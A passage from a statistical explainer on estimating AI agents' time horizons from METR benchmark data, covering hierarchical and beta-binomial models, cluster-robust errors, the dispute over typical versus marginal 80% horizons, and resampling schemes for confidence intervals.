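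Their third example is closest to METR's data. It uses 11,650 runs by four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On most tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Luettgau and colleagues gave each task a difficulty shared by all the models, and compared a binomial version with a beta-binomial one using WAIC, a score that estimates how well a model would predict new data. The beta-binomial version, which allows the success rate to differ for each combination of model, task and effort, did better. This is evidence that a shared difficulty doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for a particular model. The analysis groups GAIA's tasks only by difficulty level, so it provides no evidence about task families.

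*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis published online, applies item response theory to METR's results. Each task's difficulty depends on log human time plus a random task effect, and the model estimates all the agents' abilities together. The task effects vary widely, and the author says a sizable proportion of tasks are as hard as tasks 22 times as long. The model has no task-family effect, and the author acknowledges that its intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact.

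In the comments, a statistician who works with METR suspects that part of the spread in difficulty comes from errors in the human times. His own model treats tasks with measured times separately from those with only estimated times. This matters for long tasks, most of which have only estimated times. A model could account for the difference by giving each group its own spread in difficulty.

Mandujano Reyes tested cluster and question effects on real data, using six small language models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject alone, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points, about the same as if they had answered different questions. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired comparison. A time-horizon model with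 effects for task families but not for individual tasks would therefore lose much of the benefit of testing agents on the same tasks.

A guide from Tidyverse, a collection of software packages for the statistical language R, fits a similar question effect to results from three language models that each answered 25 questions three times. Using all three runs cut the standard error of the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 from 0.52 to 0.39 in log-odds. The guide's model doesn't account for questions that suit one language model in particular, so 0.39 is probably too small.

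### Correcting only the standard errors

The alternative is to fit METR's regression as it stands, leave the dependence out of the model, and correct only the standard errors. These are called cluster-robust errors. The analyst adds up the tasks' residuals within each family. With the slope β known, the standard error of the log horizon is

SE(log h) = √(Σ R²) / (β × Σ p(1 − p))

where R is a family's total residual, the first sum is over families and the second is over tasks. If the fit uses family weights, they multiply both the residuals and the p(1 − p) terms. When the slope is estimated too, software uses the matrix version of this formula.

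Suppose an agent attempts 20 families of two two-hour tasks, running each task once. It solves both tasks in 7 families, neither in 7 and one of the two in 6, so its horizon is two hours. With a slope of 0.8, treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% interval from 55 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes. The family totals R are +1 in 7 families, −1 in 7 and 0 in 6, so Σ R² is 14 instead of 10, and the interval widens to between 48 minutes and 5 hours. As with family averages, repeated runs need no separate correction.

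Generalised estimating equations extend this approach with a working correlation, an assumed pattern of dependence within clusters. If the working correlation is zero, they give METR's horizon and the cluster-robust errors. A nonzero correlation also changes the weights. In the cluster-trial simulation described earlier, this change produced an estimate that matched neither the average individual nor the average cluster, so a working correlation of zero is safer when family size may be informative.

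Mandujano Reyes shows that the hierarchical model and the robust formula estimate the same variance for an average score if every pair of questions within a cluster has the same correlation, and that correlation is the same in every cluster. If results are much more correlated in some families than in others, the hierarchical model's single family spread averages over these differences, while the robust formula uses each family's own residuals. The robust formula also allows for families whose results vary less than chance would predict, which a random effect can't represent because a variance can't be negative.

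For one agent's horizon, cluster-robust errors are usually the better choice. They leave the published estimate unchanged, need no priors, and don't require separating shared from agent-specific effects, which is impossible with one agent's data. However, they need many clusters. Version 1.1 has 79 families, above the usual guideline of 50, but a strong agent's horizon depends mostly on the 31 longest tasks, which can come from at most 31 families. With so few clusters, the corrected errors are probably still too small.

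A hierarchical model is preferable when the analyst has results from several agents and wants to compare them or predict how an agent will do on a new task family. It also works well for a suite with few long tasks, if the analyst reports how much the answer changes under wider and narrower priors. Where both methods are feasible, Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing them. A robust error well above the hierarchical one may mean that some families are far more alike than the model allows, or that the labels group unrelated tasks with near-copies.

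## Reading a time horizon from a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model gives two time horizons for each agent, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The typical horizon, h in the testlet model for agents, applies to a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon applies to a task drawn at random from those of a given length. To calculate it, the analyst averages the predicted success rate over the family and task effects. The two horizons usually agree at 50% success, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter.

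### Averaging steep curves

Suppose an agent has a typical horizon of two hours and a slope β of 1.2. At every length, a third of tasks have average difficulty, a third are as hard as average tasks five times as long, and a third are as easy as average tasks a fifth as long.

| Human time | Average tasks | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 43% | 97% | 75% |
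| 2 hours | 50% | 13% | 87% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 16% | 3% | 57% | 25% |

The last column is almost exactly a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, although the curve for each kind of task has a slope of 1.2. The agent succeeds on 84% of 30-minute tasks of average difficulty. Its success rate is 13 points higher on easier tasks and 41 points lower on harder ones, so averaging over difficulty lowers it. For two-hour tasks, the difference is 37 points in each direction, so averaging leaves the success rate unchanged.

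The losses and gains cancel at 50% if the spread of difficulty is symmetric in log time, so the typical and marginal horizons are equal there. The two horizons differ even at 50% if a suite has a few extremely hard tasks and no equally extreme easy ones.

### A formula for the averaged curve

When the effects are normally distributed, the averaged curve is close to another logistic curve with the same 50% horizon and a smaller slope:

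marginal slope ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346 × V), where V = β² × σ²

Here σ² is the combined variance of the family, task and agent-by-family effects in log time, and V is the same variance on the logit scale. The constant 0.346 is 1/1.7², which comes from approximating the logistic curve by a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.7. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normal effects gives a flatter cumulative normal curve.

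For example, the same agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1.2. If σ is 1.55, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. V is 3.46, and the marginal slope is 1.2/√2.197, or 0.81. The typical 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/1.2), or 38 minutes. Using 0.81 in place of 1.2 gives a marginal 80% horizon of 22 minutes. Averaging numerically gives 20 minutes, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes.

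The formula is often more useful when rearranged:

1 / (marginal slope)² = 1 / β² + 0.346 × σ²

An analyst who knows the marginal slope and the spread of difficulty can use it to find β.

Whether an effect belongs in V depends on how it enters the model. A normal effect on the log-odds flattens the average curve, but the extra variation in a beta-binomial model doesn't, because the beta distribution is centred on the curve's prediction. Nguyen and Fithian's hierarchical model has both, along with family and task effects whose spread can change with task length. Because the spread can change, no single factor describes the flattening of the whole curve, and the analyst has to average separately at each length.

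### The reanalysis of METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, made the difference between the two horizons a point of dispute. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, attributes the reanalysis to Moss. Moss estimated the standard deviation of task difficulty at 1.51 on the model's difficulty scale, which corresponds to a 4.7-fold change in equivalent task length.

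Moss's two horizons agree at 50% success. At 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten.

The gap has a modest effect on forecasts, but it matters far more to someone deciding today whether to give an agent a ten-minute task. Assuming exponential growth, Moss projects that agents will reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 on the typical definition and 20 months later, in October 2030, on the marginal one. This delay matches the size of the gap, since a 26-fold gap is 4.7 doublings and Moss's doubling time is 4.3 months.

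### Whether the spread is large enough

The 26-fold gap between 21.1 and 0.8 minutes is too large for the spread of difficulty alone to explain. With one slope for all tasks, the gap between the typical and marginal 80% horizons widens as the slope gets steeper, but only up to a limit. At that limit, the agent either always or never solves a given task, so the typical horizon is the same at every success level. The marginal 80% horizon is then the length at which the agent can solve 80% of tasks, which is 0.84 standard deviations below the 50% horizon. A standard deviation of 4.7-fold puts the limit at 4.7^0.84, or 3.7-fold, and the approximation gives 3.5-fold. A 26-fold gap would need a standard deviation of nearly 50-fold.

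Moss's model also gives each task its own slope. Weak and strong agents alike succeed about half the time on a task with a low slope, which lowers the average success rate on short tasks. To see how much this could add, suppose the slopes follow a log-normal distribution and the spread of difficulty is 4.7-fold. The result depends on whether the typical task's slope, set to 1.2 here, is the median or the mean of that distribution.

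| One standard deviation multiplies the slope by | Gap if the typical task has the median slope | Gap if it has the mean slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all slopes equal) | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2.7 | 2.3-fold | 4-fold |
| 4.5 | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |

Varying slopes could therefore explain the rest, but only if they vary enormously and "typical" means a task with the mean slope. In the last row, the mean slope is steeper than about three-quarters of the tasks' slopes, so a task with that slope is hardly typical. A third of the tasks would also have slopes below 0.2, and most agents would solve them in some runs and fail them in others. That is hard to reconcile with METR's data, in which 83% of sets of runs either all succeed or all fail. Moss published the code, so anyone could test this explanation by refitting the model with one slope for all tasks and recomputing the marginal horizon.

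### Which horizon METR's fit estimates

Moss originally wrote that METR computes roughly the typical horizon. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time-horizon paper, replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal one. When METR fits a curve, the points near one hour include every run of every task of about that length, whether easy or hard, and METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), agreed. He said that a model with an explicit difficulty term needs the extra averaging step, but a model without one captures the effect of varying difficulty in its slope.

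The arithmetic of the fit supports them. At the values of h and β that maximise METR's log-likelihood, two conditions hold:

Σ w × (S − p) = 0 and Σ w × (S − p) × log t = 0

The fitted curve reproduces the suite's average success rate, hard tasks included, and how that average falls with task length. It would match the marginal curve exactly if that curve were logistic and the suite's weighted mix of tasks were the mix of interest.

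METR's tests of other curves provide better evidence. One of them, LOESS, estimates success at each length from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's published figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes with LOESS and 70 minutes with the standard logistic fit. If the logistic fit overstated the marginal horizon tenfold, LOESS should have given a much shorter one. The check is imperfect because each local estimate uses half the data and so mixes tasks of quite different lengths.

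Moss's typical horizons also fit this reading. The four- to sixfold gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1. If these are marginal slopes and difficulty has a 4.7-fold spread, the rearranged formula gives typical 80% horizons 1.7 to 2.3 times METR's. Moss's typical horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.4 times METR's. For the newest model then in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes, a ratio of 2.6. Moss's marginal horizon for that model, about 5 minutes, stands out.

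Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR estimates the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's fit captures the marginal one either, because doing so requires averaging over the random effects. Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. A regression can estimate an average that already includes the variation in difficulty without modeling that variation, and the LOESS result suggests that the logistic shape loses little accuracy at 80%, at least for Opus 4.6.

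### Errors in the human times

Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% marginal horizons for recent leading models that were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were lower than METR's. Barry's 50% horizons were often somewhat higher than METR's too, which he attributed partly to how his model selects its data. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's mainly because Moss's single term for the spread of task difficulty also includes the errors in METR's estimated human times, whereas Barry defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

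METR estimates that the standard deviation of the error in log time is 1.05 for an estimated length and 0.78 for a single timed attempt. If Moss's spread applied equally to tasks with estimated times, estimation errors could account for nearly half of the variance in those tasks' log times (1.05² out of 1.55²). Removing these errors would lower the standard deviation from 4.7-fold to about 3.1-fold, and the largest gap that the approximation allows would fall from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold. Barry's explanation could therefore account for part of the difference between his results and Moss's, but not for a 26-fold gap, because the approximation allows at most a 3.5-fold gap even with the errors included.

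Errors in human times also affect METR's own fit. The tasks assigned a given length include some that are really longer or shorter, which flattens the curve, just as varied difficulty does. METR tried to correct for this with SIMEX, which adds more noise to the task lengths, records how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to no noise. The correction would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 50%. Even a 50% increase is smaller than Barry's factor of two.

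Moss agreed that modelling the human times would probably narrow the gap between the typical and marginal horizons. But the data Moss used had only one time per task, so the results would be "very prior-driven", as Moss thought 80% horizons already were. A later commenter, Korenblit, found individual human times in METR's public files and added a model of their errors. Widening the assumed error in the estimated lengths from 0.8 to 1.25 in log time didn't change the results much, though Korenblit's comment gives no new 80% horizons.

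Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is also hard to estimate because it lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for agents barely rises with human time. Success rates are almost flat across that range, so a difference of a few percentage points in the average can move the 80% horizon by many minutes. METR and Moss both assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes the horizon look more precisely estimated than it is.

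### What the typical horizon adds

The fitted curve of a single agent doesn't determine its typical horizon. Zhao proves a related result for survival models: the same success curve can come from tasks that each behave very differently, and repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. The same is true here. Suppose METR's fit gives an agent a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, so that its marginal 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. The rearranged formula allows any of these cases:

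| One standard deviation of difficulty | Typical slope | Typical 80% horizon | Chance that two runs of a random two-hour task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 21 minutes | 25% |
| 4.7-fold | 1.17 | 37 minutes | 34% |
| About 8-fold | Unlimited | 2 hours | 50% |

Distinguishing the three cases requires repeated runs of each task, because runs of the same task agree more often when tasks differ more in difficulty. The middle row implies that six runs would all agree on fewer than a third of the tasks near the horizon. For GPT-5 they agreed on about two-thirds, so tasks must vary more in difficulty for GPT-5 than Moss's estimate suggests. This is plausible because that estimate covers only the differences in difficulty that all agents share. However, Zhao warns that runs launched in the same batch can also agree because they share infrastructure. Comparing runs from different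 batches avoids this problem.

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task of a certain length needs the marginal horizon, because they rarely know in advance whether the task is harder than its length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon as this marginal horizon, the task length at which the success rate averaged over tasks equals the stated level. An analyst who fits a hierarchical model should therefore report the marginal horizon, and label the typical horizon as such if they include it.

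An agent with an 80% marginal horizon of 20 minutes may solve four out of five 20-minute tasks every time and always fail the fifth, rather than have an 80% chance on each task.

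## Building confidence intervals by resampling

METR's estimate of an agent's time horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, and METR can't build many new suites to see how much the estimate would vary. The bootstrap instead treats the existing suite as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have written. The analyst draws tasks from it at random, with replacement, to form a new suite, then refits the curve to get a new horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these horizons estimates how much the horizon would vary between real suites.

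Runs are grouped within tasks and tasks within families, so the analyst has to choose which of these levels to resample, whereas with independent data the analyst would resample individual observations. The choice can change the width of the confidence interval more than fivefold.

### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

METR draws at all three levels. For each agent, the procedure is:

1. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the suite (79 in version 1.1). Some families come up several times, and on average 29 don't come up at all.
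2. For each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw as many runs as the agent made, with replacement, and calculate the success rate.
4. Recompute the family weights, one over the square root of family size.
5. Refit the curve and record the 50% and 80% horizons.
6. Repeat all of this 10,000 times, sort the horizons, and take the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends of the 95% interval.

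The order of the levels and the 10,000 samples come from Kwa and colleagues, and the recomputed weights come from METR's March 2026 note. The usual practice is to draw as many units at each level as the data contain.

The last step gives a percentile interval. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January list of limitations, one of the original paper's main authors explains that the code would give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes in 2.5% of draws, because those draws happened to include harder tasks. He also says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

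Reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for these intervals. The same author cites computing time as one reason for not using a more flexible curve.

### Drawing runs, tasks or whole families

The table gives the standard error that each resampling scheme would produce on average for the invented suite of 80 families, with three tasks per family and eight runs per task. The true standard error of the agent's average success rate is 0.0323.

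| What the analyst draws | Reported standard error | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task, keeping every task | 0.0060 | 81% too small |
| Any of the 1,920 runs, ignoring tasks and families | 0.0102 | 68% too small |
| Tasks with all their runs, ignoring families | 0.0232 | 28% too small |
| Whole families, with all their tasks and runs | 0.0321 | 1% too small |
| Families, then tasks within them | 0.0350 | 8% too large |
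| Families, then tasks, then runs | 0.0355 | 10% too large |

Resampling only the runs shows how much the score would change if the agent attempted the same tasks again. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its screen, warns that intervals built this way "dramatically understate uncertainty" because they leave out differences in difficulty between scenarios. Its own method resamples scenarios within each app and then runs, but keeps the list of apps fixed, so its intervals apply only to those apps.

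Resampling from all the runs at once is a different mistake. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) works through the formula for experiments with several random seeds, several environments per seed and several trajectories per environment. A bootstrap over all the trajectories divides the variance between seeds by the number of trajectories, when it should divide by the number of seeds. In the 80-family suite, the contribution of the variance between families would be too small by a factor of 24, the number of runs per family.

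Chandrahas's Python library draws whole clusters, but the user has to define them. If the user defines the clusters as tasks, the library will ignore the families, as in the third row of the table.

### Why drawing at every level widens the interval

With F families of m tasks and K runs per task, the variance of the family averages is vF + vT/m + vR/(mK), where vF, vT and vR are again the variances between families, tasks and runs. Drawing whole families divides this by F, which is almost exactly the true variance of the overall average. (It falls short by a factor of (F − 1)/F, or 1% with 80 families.)

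Drawing tasks again within each family adds the variation between tasks a second time. Drawing runs within each task adds the variation between runs once more. For a large number of families, the three-level bootstrap reports

vF/F + vT/(F m) × [1 + (m − 1)/m] + vR/(F m K) × [1 + (m − 1)/m + (K − 1)/K]

In the true variance, each bracket would be 1. The bracket for tasks approaches 2 as families get larger, and the bracket for runs approaches 3 as both the families and the number of runs per task get larger. In the example, the brackets are 1.67 and 2.54, but the terms they multiply are small, so the standard error rises by only 10%.

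This result arises because the analyst can draw only families' observed success rates, not their true ones. An observed rate already includes chance variation from the family's tasks and runs, so it varies more than the true rate does. The result is surprising because drawing at every level seems the most faithful way to imitate how the data arose. METR chose families, then wrote tasks, then ran the agent, and Vanderbilt Biostatistics' *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* advises designing the bootstrap to approximate the process that generated the data as well as possible.

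Ren, Lai and colleagues (2010) proved in *Nonparametric bootstrapping for hierarchical data* that resampling the highest level with replacement and keeping everything below it intact is better than resampling at lower levels. Field and Welsh (2007) showed in *Bootstrapping clustered data* that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent estimates when the data follow a random-effect model, meaning that its error disappears as the number of clusters grows. Indeed's engineering post *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) compares five schemes for language-model outputs and also recommends resampling inputs and keeping all of each input's runs together.

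Simulations by Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, seem at first to conflict with this. Anglin's clusters were people who had each written several texts. Resampling people and then texts within each person gave intervals that were too wide when each person had written only a few texts. When each had written a moderate number, this method gave more accurate intervals than resampling people and keeping all their texts.

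The formula explains the first finding. The next table shows how much drawing families and then tasks overstates the standard error when there are many families and one run per task. The correlation is between tasks in the same family.

| Tasks in each family | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
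| 20 | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The excess is usually largest for small families because task-to-task variation affects their averages more. In a large family that variation mostly averages out, so counting it twice adds little.

Anglin's second finding probably reflects two errors that offset each other. A percentile interval from resampling whole clusters is a little too narrow when there are few clusters. With 20 clusters, it is about 9% narrower than the interval from the standard small-sample formula. Drawing within clusters as well adds width that makes up part of the difference, but an analyst can't count on the two errors being the same size.

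The double counting is a minor flaw for METR because many of its families contain only one task, and drawing one task from such a family always returns the same task. In a suite of single-task families with six runs per task and the same illustrative variances, the three-level bootstrap would overstate the standard error by only about 4%. Drawing whole families is still the better choice for a new analysis because it is simpler and more accurate.

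In a University of Iowa research report, the test theorists Tong and Brennan also propose corrections for designs that require resampling at several levels. They give explicit formulas that remove the bias, along with rules for choosing which level to resample depending on which variance the analyst wants to estimate. They call the rules tentative and leave right-or-wrong data, the kind that agent evaluations produce, to later work.

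### When a family comes up twice

Because families are drawn with replacement, some appear two or more times in the same resample. Each copy stands for a different family that METR might have included, so a family drawn twice should have twice its usual total weight.

Recomputing the weights can break this rule. Suppose a resample includes a four-task crossword family twice and both copies keep the label "crossword". The code then treats them as one family of eight tasks and gives each task a weight of 1/√8. Their total weight is 2.83, but it should be 4, twice the total of 2 for a single copy. In general, a family drawn c times has its total weight multiplied by √c instead of c.

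Merging the copies of a family that is drawn more than once can make the resamples too similar to one another, which makes the interval too narrow. In the 80-family example, merging reduces the standard error from drawing whole families by about 18%. If each task had a weight of 1/n, every family would have the same total weight however often it was drawn, and the standard error would be about 24% too small. Merging does not cause this problem when all tasks have equal weight.

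In the three-level bootstrap, merging the copies lowers the standard error from 0.0355 to about 0.031, which is 5% below the true value. An interval of reasonable width is therefore not evidence that the code treats copies correctly.

The same problem can occur when resampling tasks within a family. If the code calculates success rates by task name, a task drawn twice becomes a single row and counts once. If the code measures family size by counting distinct task names, it will usually count about 13 tasks in a family of 20, and each row's weight will be about 25% too high.

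METR's own bootstrap code has had a problem with weights. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from one of METR's repositories, including one that read "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes. An outside contractor took 113 minutes and got a quarter of the marks, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 scored zero on every attempt.

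The original weights would often have been correct. If the bootstrap draws n tasks for each sampled copy of a family of n tasks, and each task keeps its full-suite weight of 1/√n, every copy has the correct total weight. Recomputing the weights gives the same result if each copy has its own family label, and a worse result if copies share a label.

METR's 2026 note says that the weights are recomputed for each sample, but not how the code labels a family that is drawn twice. METR's public analysis repository, eval-analysis-public, should show this. A quick test is to force the bootstrap to draw one family twice and check that family's total weight, which should be double its usual value.

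An analyst can avoid the labelling problem by weighting rows instead of copying them. R-universe's *Package 'fwb'*, the documentation for an R package, explains that bootstrap weights should act as frequency weights, so that a unit drawn twice has a weight of 2. For horizons, the analyst would multiply each task's ordinary weight by the number of times its family was drawn, and leave the family sizes unchanged.

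The package also has a version with fractional weights, in which each cluster gets a random positive weight instead of a whole number of copies. No family ever drops out, so a resample can't lose all the tasks at some length.

Random weights should be applied only to families. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) favours multiplying independent random weights, one for each factor, for large tables such as ratings of movies by customers. According to earlier work it cites, drawing customers and movies separately gives intervals that are too wide, but usually only slightly. The error can be large for families, tasks and runs, which aren't crossed in this way. In the 80-family example, multiplying separate random weights for the family, task and run gives a standard error of about 0.050, more than 50% above the true value.

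### Long upper tails and curves that never cross 50%

The horizon of a strong agent is sensitive to its success rate on the longest tasks, and a rise in that rate lengthens the horizon more than an equal fall shortens it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks, and the resamples differ only in its success rate on eight-hour tasks. The next table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to the two rates, with equal weight on the two lengths.

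| Success on eight-hour tasks | Slope β | 50% horizon | 50% horizon if the slope stays at 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.03 | 5.4 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 55% | 0.74 | 10.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 70% | 0.43 | 58 hours | 19 hours |
| 80% | 0.17 | about 31,000 hours | 30 hours |
| 85% | 0 | none | 39 hours |

If the agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks is 55%, a fall of 15 percentage points halves the horizon, while a rise of 15 points multiplies it by more than five. With 31 independent long tasks, the standard error of the success rate would be 9 points, so about one resample in twenty would reach 70%. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 58 hours is extrapolated from the shape of the curve.

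METR's intervals show this effect. These estimates are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate the March 2026 correction to the fit.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Estimate / lower end | Upper end / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 1.1 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
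| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The interval for o3 extends by about the same factor above and below the estimate. For Opus 4.5 on the first suite, which had few long tasks, the upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on the version 1.1 suite unreliable.

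The upper end also varies more from one analysis to the next. METR has published three intervals for the same 289-minute estimate, with upper ends of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes. Random resampling alone could produce differences this large. With 10,000 resamples, the standard error of the upper end would be about 2% if the log horizons were normally distributed, and larger if their distribution had a longer tail.

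Some resamples give no horizon. In the last row of the table, the agent does equally well at both lengths, so the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. When METR added noise to the human times for Claude Opus 4.6, its LOESS fits also sometimes failed to cross 50%, so METR reported no noise-adjusted 50% horizon for that method.

Dropping resamples whose success curve never falls to 50% would bias the interval. The agent did very well on long tasks in these resamples, so they belong above all the others when the analyst sorts the horizons. If 6% of resamples fail to cross 50% and the analyst drops them, the reported upper end is about the 92nd percentile of all resamples instead of the 97.5th. Keeping them makes the upper end infinite, and the analyst can then report that the horizon is at least the lower end.

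Anglin did drop resamples in one situation, when they contained no positive cases and the statistic was the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. That is more defensible, because such resamples contain no information about the share.

Very shallow slopes also need a rule, since a horizon of 31,000 hours is no more informative than an infinite one. When METR estimated horizons from other benchmarks, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. That is a slope of about 0.36 in the formula used here. An analyst could treat the horizon as having no upper limit in any resample with a shallower slope, provided they set the cut-off in advance.

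The opposite failure is a perfect split, where the agent in some resample solves every task below, say, ten minutes and none above. The best-fitting slope is then infinite and the curve becomes a step. METR's software still includes the penalty on the slope, which is normally too weak to have an effect, but it would determine the slope in such a resample. The 50% horizon would still fall between the solved and unsolved tasks, but the 80% horizon would be almost equal to it.

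Fixing the slope prevents most of these failures. A curve with a fixed slope crosses 50% whenever the agent has at least one success and one failure, and the last column of the table shows a crossing in every case. When METR compared curves on held-out families, the one with the same slope for all agents did best on both measures of error. But the interval then leaves out uncertainty about the slope, which matters most for horizons far beyond the agent's measured tasks.

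A bootstrap also can't produce outcomes that the data don't contain. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) resamples its 40 scenarios with replacement and keeps both runs of each scenario together. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures, so every resample had none either, and the interval was a single point at zero. The paper therefore reports a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact formula for proportions, which puts the failure rate at no more than about 8.8%.

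The same thing happens to a weak agent that fails every long task. If it fails 31 independent tasks of eight hours or more, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 11%, but every resample will show 0%.

Anglin's remedy for proportions is to add one or two imaginary successes, and the same number of imaginary failures, to the data before resampling. An analyst could do something similar for horizons by adding a very short task that the agent solves and a very long one that it fails. But the length chosen for the imaginary failure would partly determine the upper end of the interval.

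### Percentile, wild cluster and Bayesian intervals

An analyst can also build other intervals from the same resamples, such as the basic bootstrap interval. It assumes that the estimate differs from the true value by as much, and in the same direction, as the resampled estimates differ from the original estimate. On the log scale, this reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, the basic interval would run from 66 minutes to 12 hours 39 minutes, while the percentile interval runs from 110 minutes to about 21 hours.

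The percentile interval is the better choice for horizons. In the table of eight-hour success rates, the horizon rises steadily with the rate, and the rate's sampling error is roughly symmetrical, so a percentile interval for the rate converts directly into one for the horizon. The horizon interval's long upper tail is a real feature of the measurement, because long horizons are harder to tell apart than short ones.

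The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval shifts the percentiles based on the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate and a measure of skewness. The analyst gets the skewness measure by leaving out one unit at a time and refitting. For clustered data the unit should be the family, so METR's suite would need 79 extra fits per agent. If only 45% of resamples fell below the estimate, the correction for bias alone would put the ends of a 95% interval at the 1.4th and 95.6th percentiles. The extra fits also show whether removing any one family changes the horizon a lot.

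The wild cluster bootstrap, which econometricians use when there are few clusters, keeps every family in the data, so it can't produce a resample without long tasks. The analyst fits the curve with the horizon fixed at a candidate value and adds up each family's residuals. The analyst then flips the sign of each family's total at random, thousands of times, and rejects the candidate if the real sum of the totals lies outside the middle 95% of the flipped sums. The interval consists of all the candidates that are not rejected. The method does assume that a family's total is as likely to be positive as negative when the candidate is the true horizon.

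The example with 20 families of two two-hour tasks each shows how the methods compare. The agent solves both tasks in 7 families, one in 6 and neither in 7. The slope is fixed at 0.8.

| Method | 95% interval for the two-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Tasks treated as independent | 55 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Cluster-robust standard error | 48 minutes to 5 hours |
| Bootstrap of whole families | 48 minutes to 5 hours |
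| Bootstrap of families, then tasks | 42 minutes to 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 41 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

The bootstrap of whole families matches the cluster-robust formula. The other two intervals are wider because drawing tasks within families counts some variation twice, and because the wild bootstrap recalculates the family totals for each candidate horizon, and those totals spread out as the candidate moves away from the data. With 20 families, some widening is appropriate. With a real suite, the analyst must also estimate the slope, and the bootstrap then shows the long upper tail, which the robust formula misses.

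To get a Bayesian interval from the hierarchical model, the analyst calculates the marginal horizon for each set of parameter values that the sampler draws and takes the middle 95% of the results. This requires one fit instead of 10,000, and it counts the variation between families, tasks and runs once each. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simple intervals, a bootstrap over items and a cluster bootstrap, on question-answering benchmarks and one agentic benchmark. It reports that the methods that ignore the hierarchy give biased performance estimates.

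For a strong agent, though, the priors can determine the upper end of a Bayesian interval. A prior that makes slopes below 0.3 very unlikely rules out nearly all of the extreme horizons in the table of eight-hour tasks, much as fixing the slope does. The resulting interval is narrower than METR's because of an assumption about how fast success declines beyond the longest tasks. An analyst who reports a Bayesian interval should refit the model with a wider prior on the slope and show both upper ends.

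## Matching the interval to the question asked

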